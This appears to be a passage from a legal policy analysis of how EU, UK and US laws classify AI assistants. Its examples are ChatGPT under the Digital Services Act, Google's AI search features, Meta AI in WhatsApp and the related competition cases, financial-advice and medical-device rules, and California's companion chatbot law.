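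OpenAI could respond that private conversation is a separate service, since the DSA's fifteenth recital limits its rules to those of a company's services that fall within its scope. That argument is weaker for ChatGPT than for Snapchat, because Snapchat's users can tell whether they are sending a message or posting in public, while ChatGPT's users make no such choice.

The other way is through the search service, and it would work even if the chat function were not a related system. OpenAI must assess risks from the service's design, which includes how the model selects, ranks and cites sources, so regulators could also ask about the model's training. This would cover a model that gives misleading summaries of election news, but perhaps not one that encourages a lonely teenager to confide in it every night.

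### Why the platform label might have helped OpenAI

The Commission could also have considered designating ChatGPT as a very large online platform. The Next Web argues that this would have given OpenAI a liability shield. Platform law protects companies from liability for content their users upload, so calling ChatGPT a platform would imply that its answers were user content that OpenAI merely stored. A person defamed by ChatGPT might then have to show that OpenAI knew about the false statement and failed to remove it.

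The platform label could help OpenAI avoid liability, but it would not be enough by itself. The exemption covers information that a user provided and asked the company to store, and the eighteenth recital excludes information from the provider itself. A court could treat ChatGPT as a platform for custom GPTs and still hold OpenAI responsible for what the model writes. The search label does not rule out protection either, because the Act lets search engines use the exemptions if they work as a conduit, cache or host. The Commission's choice avoided giving OpenAI a useful argument, but it did not settle who is liable for a chatbot's answers.

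Classification as a search engine also had a drawback, because online platforms owe duties that search engines do not, including avoiding manipulative interface design and protecting minors. A very large online search engine (VLOSE) must consider these risks in its assessment, but the specific prohibitions do not apply to it.

Part of ChatGPT may still be an online platform. Lorente and Gardhouse think public custom GPTs meet the definition, because any registered user can find and open them. They think shared conversations do not yet meet it, because people need the link and ChatGPT has no public directory. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, by contrast, a share button was enough to make Tansy a user-to-user service. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many Europeans use custom GPTs, so it is unclear whether custom GPTs could reach 45 million users on their own. OpenAI runs a form for reporting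 illegal content under Article 16, which applies to hosting services, so it seems to accept that it hosts something.

### The risks that fall between the categories

Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, called ChatGPT "much more than a search engine". She said the Act's strongest duties do not cover the risks particular to chatbots, such as users' emotional dependence on them and designs that manipulate people or keep them hooked. She wants the Commission to explain how current law deals with these risks.

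João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, says ChatGPT is hard to classify under the Digital Services Act (DSA) because it is part search engine, part online platform and part something like a publisher of its own content. The DSA has no category for publishers because it governs how companies handle material that other people produce.

Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Politico that the AI Act's guidance on the most capable models focuses more on "so-called existential risks" than on fundamental rights. The main risks it covers include weapons, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, so a teenager's dependence on a chatbot is unlikely to count as one. But Leufer sees the designation as a chance for the Commission to examine ChatGPT's design decisions, as it did when it pursued Meta over addictive design.

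Bassini is more optimistic than Schaldemose. He expects the Commission to be able to require measures that protect users' physical and mental wellbeing, including emergency mechanisms for someone in immediate danger. The Commission's announcement lists minors and mental wellbeing among the risks that OpenAI must assess, but the same list applies to Reddit and Roblox, designated the same day, so it is weak evidence about how the rules apply to ChatGPT's private conversations. Whether Bassini or Schaldemose is right depends largely on the related-system argument.

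One advantage of EU law is that its definition of illegal content covers "any information" that breaks the law. Content written by a model can therefore qualify, whereas Britain's rules for social networks exclude it.

OpenAI could try to escape the heavier duties by moving search out of the chatbot and into a separate app. The designation would then fit only the search app, or lapse if that app's audience stayed below 45 million for a full year. A change made only in the EU and just before January 2027 would look like arbitrage by the tests from finance. But OpenAI would be taking a feature away from a product that 185.6 million Europeans use for search, and probably sending some of them to competitors.

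Being a search engine also has benefits. In July 2026 the European Commission told Google to share search data with rivals (*Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). According to Search Engine Journal, chatbots with search can qualify for that data if they meet the Digital Markets Act's definition of a search engine.

### AI answers inside Google Search

Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024. When someone enters a query, Google's model summarizes relevant results, and the summary appears on the results page with links to sources. AI Mode opens a separate page with a chatbot-like interface where people can ask follow-up questions.

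The Commission's April 2023 designation of Google Search applies to the service as it changes, so AI Overviews and AI Mode did not need their own designations. Article 3(j) covers results in any format, which includes written summaries as well as lists of links. Google cannot argue that too few people use AI Overviews, because the user threshold applies to Google Search as a whole. AI Mode is a slightly less obvious case because it looks more like a separate product, but people reach it through Google Search and use it to search the web.

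The duties for very large services applied to AI Overviews from the day Google launched them in the EU, while OpenAI had almost two years between adding search and its designation. The order in which a company combines search and chat matters because a feature added to a designated service is covered at once, but a chatbot that adds the same feature is covered only after it reaches 45 million users and is designated.

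Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul (2025), in *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”*, a report for AI Forensics, compared Microsoft's Copilot inside the Bing search engine, Gemini across Google's services, and ChatGPT as a standalone app. They found that the law treated the three differently, though all answer people's questions. They want DSA-style oversight of information risks wherever a company puts the model. They note that a regulator can have an existing web page removed from search results, whereas a provider has to prevent or redirect a harmful AI answer as the model generates it. Duties written for search results may therefore need new methods even where they clearly apply.

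The Gemini app can search the web, so it is probably a search engine by the reasoning the Commission applied to ChatGPT. But Google Search's designation does not automatically extend to the app, and when the Commission designated ChatGPT, the only other very large online search engines (VLOSEs) were Google Search and Bing. If someone asked AI Mode and the Gemini app the same question, only AI Mode's answer would clearly be subject to the full set of VLOSE duties.

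The main complaint about AI Overviews is that people read the summary and never visit the websites behind it. Lorente and Gardhouse cite Pew Research Center research that found Google users were almost half as likely to click on links when they saw an AI summary. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of query that produce summaries, since a simple factual question needs less reading than a complicated one. According to Verfassungsblog, publishers surveyed by the Reuters Institute expect their search traffic to fall by 43% over three years, though they have a stake in the outcome.

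The DSA treats harm to media pluralism as a systemic risk, so Google must consider whether its summaries deprive news sites of readers, though it does not have to pay those sites. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is using the Act's data-access rules to investigate this effect. From January, outside researchers will be able to request similar data from OpenAI. This access may be more useful than the companies' own assessments, given how little X's reports revealed about Grok.

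Google is a search engine under the DSA, but its own model writes the text of an AI Overview. If that text contains a false statement, Google would have difficulty calling it third-party information to avoid liability, even if the model based it on other people's pages.

### Britain's competition designation

In 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to decide which of these products belonged together. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets it give a company "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity if the company has substantial and entrenched market power in that activity and a position of strategic significance. The status allows the CMA to write rules for that company, called conduct requirements, but brings no detailed duties by itself.

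On 10 October 2025 the CMA designated Google in general search, where Google handles more than 90% of UK searches. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant, an exclusion the CMA promised to keep under review.

Including the AI features in the designation prevented a gap. Otherwise, Google could have moved more of its search business outside the rules each time a summary replaced a list of links. There is also a reasonable case for leaving Gemini out. People use assistants to draft letters and write code as well as to search, and Google's power in search does not prove that it dominates assistants, where ChatGPT is a strong competitor.

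AI Mode and Gemini are close substitutes. Both let people hold a conversation with a Google model that can search the web, and Google can influence which one they use through its apps and home page. Brunnermeier and colleagues advised against putting a boundary between such products. If people moved from AI Mode to Gemini, even without Google trying to avoid regulation, the CMA would have to reconsider the scope of its designation to cover that use.

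The CMA proposed its first conduct requirements in January 2026. Google would have to rank results fairly, including in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and make it easier to choose another search engine. Publishers could stop Google from using their content in AI features such as AI Overviews, or using it to train AI models outside Google Search.

The proposal on publishers shows how a rule can affect products other than the one that triggered it. Google collects web pages for its search engine, which publishers can hardly do without, and can use the same pages to develop other products. A limit on that use would also apply when Google uses the pages to develop a model that powers Gemini, even though Gemini is outside the designation. It would not address other risks in the Gemini app.

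| Product | Top tier of the EU's Digital Services Act | UK strategic market status |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Overviews | Covered as part of Google Search | Included |
| Google's AI Mode | Very probably covered as part of Google Search | Included |
| Gemini app | Not designated when ChatGPT was | Left out, under review |
| ChatGPT when it searches | Covered, with full duties from January 2027 | Not part of the Google decision |
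| ChatGPT when it does not search | Disputed | Not part of the Google decision |

The two laws treat the products differently because they address different problems. The DSA applies according to audience size, so a popular newcomer such as ChatGPT qualifies even if it has little market power. The CMA looks for entrenched power, so it could include a newly launched Google AI feature, while ChatGPT's large audience would not be enough to bring OpenAI under the same rules.

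## An assistant inside a messaging app: Meta AI and WhatsApp

Google and OpenAI combined AI with services for finding public information. WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, mostly carries private conversations, which lawmakers have been wary of regulating because enforcing the rules can mean reading people's messages. In March 2025 Meta began adding its assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in Europe. Talking to it feels much like messaging a friend, but the other party is Meta, whose model writes every reply. A rule about what the model may write would not require anyone to read messages between two people, so the main reason for not regulating private messages is much weaker here.

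The EU and Britain limit their regulation of private messages in different ways. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does not treat private messaging as an online platform, so most of its content rules do not apply. Britain's Online Safety Act covers WhatsApp as a user-to-user service, because a message is content that one user shares with another. However, the regulator, Ofcom, cannot use its codes of practice to recommend software that scans private messages. It can separately require such software to tackle child sexual abuse material, but a minister told Parliament in 2023 that Ofcom could do so only where scanning was technically feasible.

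If a friend encourages a teenager to self-harm on WhatsApp, the message is user-generated content under Britain's Online Safety Act, and WhatsApp has duties to reduce the risk even though it cannot read the message. Meta owns both WhatsApp and the model behind Meta AI, but under Ofcom's reading of the Act, those duties would not cover the same words written by Meta AI in a private chat unless they came from a web search.

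### What happens to one question

Suppose a fifteen-year-old opens Meta AI in WhatsApp and asks how to lose ten kilos in a month.

Messages between people on WhatsApp are end-to-end encrypted, so only the devices in the conversation hold the keys to read them. But when someone asks Meta AI a question about dieting, Meta is the recipient, and its servers must read the text before the model can answer. In a group chat, anyone can bring in Meta AI by typing its name. Meta says the assistant sees only the messages that people share with it, but one member can share what another wrote.

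For some WhatsApp features, such as summaries of unread messages, Meta has built a system called Private Processing, which runs the model on sealed-off hardware so that Meta cannot read the messages. If a summary caused harm, this protection would probably leave Meta and regulators with no record to check.

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which Britain kept in its own version, applies to almost any company that handles personal data, whatever service it provides, so it covers chatbots too. Meta needs a legal basis for using the teenager's question, must explain what it does with it, and needs a stronger justification if the text reveals something about the teenager's health. But these rules mainly govern how Meta handles the question, so Meta could comply with all of them and still recommend a dangerous diet.

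If a child asks Meta AI for advice about food, Britain's duties to protect children probably cover the answer only if Meta AI searches the web for it. In the EU, the AI Act requires Meta to make clear that the user is talking to a machine, but it contains no general duty to give a child safe advice about food.

**Competition law** has no bearing on the answer itself. It concerns why the teenager asked Meta AI and not another company's assistant.

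The same app can hold four kinds of conversation, and the content rules differ for each.

| On WhatsApp, a user sends | Who receives it | Do the DSA's duties for very large platforms apply? | Do the UK's illegal content and children's duties apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message to a friend | The friend | No | Yes, with limits on scanning |
| A question to Meta AI | Meta | Disputable | Only if Meta AI searches the web |
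| A question to a rival's chatbot | The rival company | Not through WhatsApp's designation | Possibly, even without a search |
| A post to a public channel | Anyone who follows it | Yes | Yes |

A rival's chatbot on WhatsApp may be more heavily regulated than Meta AI because the Online Safety Act does not count a bot as a user if the service's own provider controls it. Meta controls Meta AI, but not an account that OpenAI runs on WhatsApp. If OpenAI's account also interacts with what users write, its replies could be user-generated content, and WhatsApp could owe duties for them that it might not owe for the same replies from Meta AI.

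### What WhatsApp's designation covers

In January 2026 the European Commission designated WhatsApp a very large online platform under the DSA because of Channels, a feature that lets a person or organisation broadcast posts to an unlimited number of followers. Channels is open to the public and had passed 45 million monthly users in the EU. The designation does not cover private messaging.

Meta must therefore assess the risks of Channels and of its related systems. If Meta AI recommended channels to follow or summarised their posts, Meta would struggle to leave the assistant out of that assessment. But a private question to Meta AI about dieting is connected to Channels only because both are in the same app. The related-system argument is therefore weaker here than it was for ChatGPT, whose chat and search functions share a model and a window.

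The Commission could also treat Meta AI as a search engine, as it did ChatGPT. It would then have to decide which users to count. Meta offers the assistant in WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram and Messenger as well as in its own app, and counting all of these as one service would make it much easier to reach 45 million users.

Facebook and Instagram are themselves very large online platforms. Meta AI is more likely to fall within their risk assessments, as Grok does on X, because the designations cover the social networks rather than one feature of a messaging app.

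### Italy opens a case

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans the abuse of a dominant position in any market, so competition authorities did not need to decide what kind of service Meta AI was. Their main scope question was whether Meta was dominant in messaging.

The Italian Competition Authority (2025) announced an investigation on 30 July 2025, a day after it inspected Meta's Italian subsidiary. It objected that Meta had pre-installed Meta AI without users asking for it, placed it prominently on the screen and built it into the search bar. The authority suspected tying, in which a company uses a dominant product to push a separate one. It also worried that users would become locked in, because the assistant's answers could become more useful as it gathered information about them.

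Companies can connect their own systems to WhatsApp through its business API, as an airline might to answer customers, and AI companies used the API to offer their assistants inside WhatsApp. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to bar AI providers from the API where AI was the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality". Meta would decide this "in its sole discretion", according to the terms that the Italian Competition Authority quoted. The ban applied immediately to newcomers and from 15 January 2026 to companies already on WhatsApp. A travel agent could keep a chatbot that helped with bookings, but ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke had to leave.

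Meta had in effect written its own scope test, which sorted chatbots by function, as the Online Safety Act does. The test left the same kind of difficult cases, such as a travel agent's bot that will chat about anything. But Meta decided those cases itself while offering a competing product.

In November the Italian Competition Authority added the new terms to its investigation, reasoning that consumers seldom change their habits and so would be slow to switch back to a rival. On 24 December, ten weeks after the terms appeared, it imposed interim measures, which are temporary orders that an authority can make before deciding whether a company has broken the law. The Italian Competition Authority's *Meta AI* (2025) explains that Meta had to suspend the terms to keep WhatsApp open to its competitors. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, a legal commentary,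 had long favoured such a step because it considered the abuse clear and the harm to competition already under way.

### The Commission takes over

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 4 December 2025, covering the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) except Italy. In February 2026 it sent Meta a statement of objections proposing interim measures. Meta replied on 2 March and two days later let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee.

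The Commission concluded that the fee had the same effect as the ban. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner for competition, told reporters that rivals could not sustain the fee but gave no figures (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Even a modest fee could have this effect, because assistants exchange far more messages with each person than an airline does. If Meta charged five cents for each reply, someone who received 20 replies a day would cost a rival €30 a month, more than many people pay for an AI subscription. Meta AI would either not pay the fee or pay it to Meta itself.

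In April the Commission proposed ordering Meta to restore the old terms and extended its investigation to Italy (European Commission, *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*, 2026). Ribera said Meta had replaced a legal ban with a pricing policy of similar effect (Torbidoni, *The EU calls on Meta to reinstate third-party AI assistants on WhatsApp*, 2026). In May Meta offered a month of free access (Hancock, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*), but the Commission continued with the case.

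On 9 June 2026 it imposed the interim measures. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) gives three findings:

- Meta appears to have been dominant in consumer messaging apps across the European Economic Area since at least January 2023.
- It appears to have abused that position by refusing access to infrastructure that it had developed for other companies and previously opened to them.
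- Waiting for a final decision would risk serious and irreparable harm, because the market for AI assistants is at a stage where newcomers can still challenge large companies.

Meta had five working days to restore access free of charge, on the terms in force before 15 October 2025. It faces fines of up to 10% of annual turnover if it does not comply. The order lasts until the Commission's final decision, or until June 2029 at the latest.

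The finding that the infrastructure was already open matters legally. A company can usually refuse to share something it built for itself unless competitors cannot do without it. In 2025 the EU's highest court held, in a case about Google's Android Auto, that this strict test does not apply to a platform developed with other companies' use in mind. Rival assistants might fail the strict test because they have their own apps and websites, but Meta built the business API for others to use.

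The Commission published its full decision in October. It had rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified keeping them out and that the fee restored real access, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta has also complained that some of the world's largest companies can now use a product for free that European businesses pay for. This complaint is fair about OpenAI but weaker about small assistants. Commissioner Ribera answered the charge that the order was excessive by saying that it only required Meta to return to what it had done until January (*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026).

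Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The appeal does not automatically suspend the order, but Meta can ask the court to suspend it. In 2001 the Commission ordered IMS Health, a company that sells data on medicine sales, to license its system to competitors, and a court suspended that order within months. The order against Meta is only the second of its kind under the EU's current competition procedure, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

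By late 2026, neither case had produced a final ruling on whether Meta broke the law. The Commission's investigation was still open and had no deadline. The Italian authority had closed its case without a finding in June, the day before the Commission's order, because the Commission's extension had removed its power to apply Article 102 to the conduct, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta* explains. National regulators face a similar bar under the DSA in the Grok case.

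This handover may have left the original complaint about merging the two products unresolved. Italy first investigated Meta's decision to build its assistant into WhatsApp and later added the exclusion of rivals. The Commission's announcements describe a case about rivals' access and do not mention pre-installation. Armellini (2026), in *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*, reports that the Commission's investigation covers "the same issue", so it might still examine pre-installation as well.

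### Why the Digital Markets Act was not enough

The EU passed the Digital Markets Act so that it would not have to prove an abuse each time a large platform shut out competitors. The Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper and lists its "core platform services", which can fall into any of ten categories, including search engines, social networks, operating systems and messaging services. Specific duties then apply to each listed service.

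The EU's Digital Markets Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has either annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and also runs a core platform service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. It normally has to meet the user thresholds in each of the last three financial years.

WhatsApp is one of Meta's designated services, but its main duty to open up is to let competing messaging services exchange messages with it. An AI assistant is not a competing messaging service, so the Commission turned to ordinary competition law, where cases usually take longer (The Irish Times, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents*, 2026).

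Google's position was different because the Act requires a designated operating system to work with other companies' products. In July 2026 the Commission used that duty to set binding measures for AI assistants on Android, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. Such proceedings have a six-month deadline. The developer of a rival assistant could therefore use a faster legal process to gain access to an Android phone than to a messaging app on that phone.

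The Digital Markets Act already lists virtual assistants as a core platform service, but the Commission has not designated any. The Act defines them as software that processes requests or questions and, in response, provides access to other services or controls physical devices. Legislators had voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri in mind. Meta AI does not clearly fit the definition when it explains a diet from what its model learned in training, but it would fit better if it could order the food. Assistants are moving towards this definition as they become able to book, buy and send things for people.

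Meta AI launched in the EU only in 2025, so it could not meet the three-year condition before 2028. The Commission could designate it sooner through a market investigation, which can take about a year, but it would have to show that the assistant is an important gateway between businesses and customers. That is harder to show for a chatbot than for a shopping site.

Meta could argue that an assistant inside WhatsApp is not a separate service. The General Court rejected a similar argument about Messenger, Meta's other messaging app, in June 2026. According to the press release on the judgment, *Digital Markets Act* (General Court of the European Union, 2026), Messenger was distinct from Facebook despite their integration because it had standalone apps, people could use it independently, and Meta promoted business tools specific to it. The Commission did not have to exclude people who used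 both services from Messenger's user count. Meta AI also has its own app, so it would probably pass the first two tests, and people who reach it through WhatsApp could count towards its user total.

The same judgment makes designation harder in another way. The court annulled Meta's designation for Marketplace, its service for buying and selling goods. On 31 July 2023, five weeks before the designation, Meta had limited how many listings each user could publish, which removed the criterion the Commission used to identify business users. The court held that the Commission could not rely solely on data from the previous three years and had to analyse what the change meant. It did not rule that Marketplace was outside the Act.

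Under the timing test from finance, a redesign that close to a designation could be arbitrage, though Meta may also have wanted fewer traders on the site. The ruling could be a serious burden when applied to AI assistants, because companies change them constantly and the Commission would have to assess the product as it stood on the day of its decision.

The Act also bars a gatekeeper from combining personal data from a core platform service with data from its other services, or using it across them, unless the user consents. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under this rule for making users choose between paying and letting it combine their data for advertising. The rule protects WhatsApp's data even though Meta AI is not a designated core platform service. Meta would need consent to feed someone's WhatsApp contacts into a separate assistant, or to use WhatsApp data to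 choose advertisements on Instagram.

Several laws apply differently depending on whether Meta AI is a separate service or part of WhatsApp, and the classification that benefits Meta varies by law. If the assistant is only a feature of WhatsApp, Italy's tying argument fails because tying requires two products, and the limit on using data across services has less effect. But as a feature, the assistant is also part of a service covered by the Online Safety Act. No single authority decides the question for every law, so Meta could describe the assistant differently to each regulator.

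The Digital Markets Act required the Commission to review the Act by May 2026, and the Commission's 2025 consultation for that review asked how well it worked for AI. Adding chatbots to the list of core platform services would remove the doubt about virtual assistants but leave the three-year condition in place. That condition is meant to identify companies with lasting power, so it delays action in a market that changes within months.

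### What competition law can do about safety

Competition authorities could act on Meta AI without fitting it into a regulatory category, and fairly quickly. Italy's order came ten weeks after the change in terms and the Commission's came eight months after, though the main investigation may last years. But Article 102 applies only because Meta is dominant. It would not apply to a small messaging app that pre-installed the same assistant and excluded every competitor, even though a teenager could get the same dangerous answer there.

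The order also sets no standard for the assistants it lets in. Opening WhatsApp to rivals makes switching easier, and in the worked example easier switching increased movement in both directions. Some users may switch to a more careful assistant than Meta AI, and others to one that refuses less. Ribera defends the order as preserving choice, but choice protects people best when they can judge the options. A fifteen-year-old usually cannot compare how several chatbots respond to questions about eating.

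A duty to admit competitors could make it harder for a host service to exclude a dangerous chatbot. The risk looks manageable, because a dominant company can defend a restriction that has an objective justification. Meta would find it easier to justify a safety standard that it also applied to Meta AI than a ban on all rival assistants.

Competition authorities can sometimes enforce other laws indirectly. In 2023 the EU's highest court held, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, that such an authority may consider breaches of data protection law when deciding whether a dominant company has abused its position. The authority must first consult the data protection regulators. The same reasoning might extend to online safety law, but only where a company has broken a rule, and Meta AI's private answers may not break any.

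Italy's original complaint was the part of the competition cases most directly relevant to safety. If the authority had found that Meta illegally tied the assistant to WhatsApp, it could have required Meta to ask people before adding it, or to let them remove it. Either remedy would have reduced the number of teenagers who came across Meta AI without looking for it. An order about rivals' access leaves Meta AI in the search bar.

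## Laws that attach to what the assistant does: advice, companionship and altered images

Competition authorities could act on Meta AI because Meta dominates messaging, and Ofcom could act on Grok because X is a social network. Some other laws apply because of what a product does. In Britain, anyone in the business of recommending investments needs authorisation. In the United States, anyone selling a treatment for depression must deal with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. Both requirements apply whether the product is a bank's app or a chatbot. Lawmakers have recently written similar rules for companion chatbots and for tools that undress people in photographs.

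These laws apply to what an assistant does, but each still needs a test of what it covers, and lawmakers wrote most of these tests with single-purpose products in mind. A general-purpose assistant can give financial advice, comfort a user and edit photographs in the same conversation.

### Financial advice in Britain

A firm needs FCA authorisation if it carries out a specified activity relating to a specified product "by way of business". *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA's board commissioned, adds that the firm could be a bank, a technology company or a dentist.

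For investments, the regulated activity is advising someone on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. Tansy gives general information if it says that shares have usually beaten cash over twenty years, but telling someone to "sell your bank shares and buy this fund" looks like regulated advice.

The legal definition of investment advice is broader for Tansy's maker, which is not authorised, than for a bank. Since 2018, most authorised firms have given regulated investment advice only when they make a personal recommendation, meaning one that they present as suitable for the customer or base on the customer's circumstances. For everyone else, an opinion on the merits of a particular investment can be enough.

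The business test favours Tansy's maker. For investments, the test is met only if the advising is a business in its own right. The maker sells access to an assistant that mostly drafts emails and answers homework questions, so it can argue that it is not in the business of investment advice. British law similarly lets newspapers print share tips without authorisation if giving such advice is not their principal purpose.

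This helps explain the FCA's position that general-purpose chatbots are outside the perimeter and tools built to give financial advice are probably inside. The position is still open to challenge, and the solicitor Gareth Fatchett asks in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026) whether it survives scrutiny, though he accepts that there are "genuine legal complications". The wording on advice gives the challenge some support, because a chatbot that recommends a named fund to a named person fits the description of the activity. The business test is the FCA's better argument, but it gets weaker as chatbot companies find ways to earn money from financial questions. If Tansy's maker took a fee each time a user opened an account that Tansy had recommended, it would be hard to call the recommendation incidental.

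Mills lists subscription tiers, referral arrangements and paid placement among the developments that could establish such businesses outside the perimeter before regulators adapt.

The Mills Review found that about 26% of consumers trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, while only 9% use traditional advisers. Many do not know what protection they have. In an April 2026 survey of 5,026 people for the FCA, only 40% correctly said that there was no formal way to seek redress after bad advice from a general-purpose tool, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). A smaller FCA survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who held or were considering investments found that 44% of the younger respondents wrongly thought AI-generated financial information was regulated.

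In *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), a speech on 19 October, the FCA's Jessica Rusu asked the makers of general-purpose tools to attach clear and consistent disclaimers to financial information. A disclaimer might correct the mistaken belief, but it would not give anyone a right to compensation. It could also strengthen a company's argument that it never meant to give advice, leaving it more safely outside the perimeter.

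Authorised firms complain that they cannot offer the personal help that an unregulated chatbot can. The FCA has tried to loosen this constraint with "targeted support", which lets a firm recommend something to a group of customers with common characteristics. A bank could suggest, for example, that people of a certain age with large cash savings consider a pension contribution. Tansy can use one person's salary, debts and plans to produce an answer for that person alone. If customers find Tansy's help more useful, they have a reason to leave the regulated product, just as savers had a reason to leave banks when money market funds paid more.

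Mills sorts uses of AI by how much the person delegates. The perimeter works well when someone uses AI as a tool, is strained when the AI recommends and the person decides, and may no longer fit when the AI acts within limits while the person only monitors. Arguably, some of the strain would ease at that last stage, because arranging investments and making payments are regulated activities too, and a company would find it harder to argue that moving a customer's money was only conversation.

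The review recommended that the FCA examine general-purpose models outside the perimeter within three to six months, or by early January 2027. The examination would cover savings, pensions, mortgages and debt as well as investments, and would consider how the business test applies to a chatbot. In September, Hughes (2026) reported in *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution* that the FCA was still considering whether to carry it out. By October the FCA was incorporating six of the review's seven recommendations into its existing work. As a general policy, it does not plan "extra regulations for AI".

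### When software becomes a medical device in the United States

American law defines a medical device mainly by its intended use. The definition covers a product intended to diagnose, cure, treat or prevent a disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Software alone can meet it. The FDA infers intended use from evidence such as advertising, labels and the maker's public statements, so two identical programs can have different legal status if their makers describe them differently.

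In 2016 Congress excluded some software from the definition of a medical device, including software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle that is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease or condition. Separately, under its general-wellness policy, the FDA does not enforce device rules against low-risk products that promote general health or link a healthy habit to a lower risk of a chronic illness. An app that offers help with stress or relaxation can fit these categories, but one that claims to treat an anxiety disorder cannot.

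A user can see very little difference between a relaxation app and a treatment for anxiety. Someone kept awake by worry might describe the same symptoms to both and get the same reply from a language model, but only the treatment would need FDA oversight.

Another exclusion covers some software that helps doctors make decisions, provided the doctor can independently review the reasons for its recommendations. The exclusion does not cover software that advises patients directly. The same model could therefore be outside the device rules when a psychiatrist consults it and inside them when a company offers it to patients as a treatment.

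Congress also wrote a rule for products with several functions. If only one function meets the definition of a medical device, the FDA regulates only that function, although it can consider how the others affect it. This rule is more useful for merged products than most of the laws in the earlier sections, because a messaging app that added a treatment for depression would not become a medical device as a whole. But the rule depends on someone being able to separate the functions, and a chatbot has no fixed point at which conversation about a bad week becomes therapy.

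**Mental-health chatbots.** On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression, and then how the risks would change if people could get it without a prescription or if children used it. At the time, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health. The questions were about products that claim to treat a condition, and they left open what to do about ChatGPT, which makes no such claim but which many people use for the same purpose.

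Woebot, an early mental-health chatbot that relied on scripted replies, closed its app in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Its users could move to general-purpose chatbots that had never sought authorisation. This is only one case, and Woebot also had to compete with chatbots that conversed much more naturally. Still, it fits Goodhart's boundary problem, in which regulation pushes activity outside the perimeter.

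Several states have used other tests to regulate the same function. An Illinois law of August 2025 bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots applies if the supplier says the chatbot can provide therapy, or if a reasonable person would believe it can. Utah's law closes part of the gap in the FDA's test because it could cover a company based on how its chatbot behaves, whatever its advertisements say.

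### Companion chatbots

Many people use chatbots for company rather than treatment. Character.AI and Replika let users talk to a persona that remembers them and may express affection. New York and California passed laws about this use after several deaths, including that of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had a long romantic exchange with a Character.AI persona.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human traits and sustaining a relationship across several conversations. Coverage depends on what the system can do, whether or not its maker calls it a companion.

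Operators must maintain and publish a procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide and self-harm, including referring at-risk users to crisis services. They must tell users that the chatbot is a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If they know a user is a child, they must also give regular reminders and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People harmed by a breach can sue.

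The definition is so broad that the exclusions do much of the work.

| What SB 243 excludes | Condition for staying excluded | How a merged product could lose the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Bots for customer service, business operations, research or technical help | People use the bot only for those purposes | A shop replaces its returns bot with a general assistant that remembers customers |
| Characters in video games | The character can discuss only the game, and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct | A studio connects a scripted character to a general language model |
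| Stand-alone voice-activated speakers | The device does not sustain a relationship or produce replies likely to provoke emotion | An update adds memory and a warmer manner, or the assistant also appears in a phone app |

A company can cross any of these lines through a change its engineers see as an upgrade. The game exclusion is the most demanding, because the character must be *unable* to discuss the forbidden subjects. Language models are hard to restrict in this way, so a studio might think its character could discuss only the game until a player found a way to talk to it about suicide.

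The customer-service exclusion depends partly on what users do. Suppose the travel company's trip planner, built on Tansy's model, starts remembering customers to suggest better holidays, and a widower begins talking to it every evening about the places he visited with his wife. Although the company designed it as a booking tool, people no longer use it only for customer service, so the planner loses the exclusion. Its memory and conversational manner could then bring it within the main definition. Without the memory, it would probably fall outside the law even without the exclusion, because it could not sustain a relationship across conversations.

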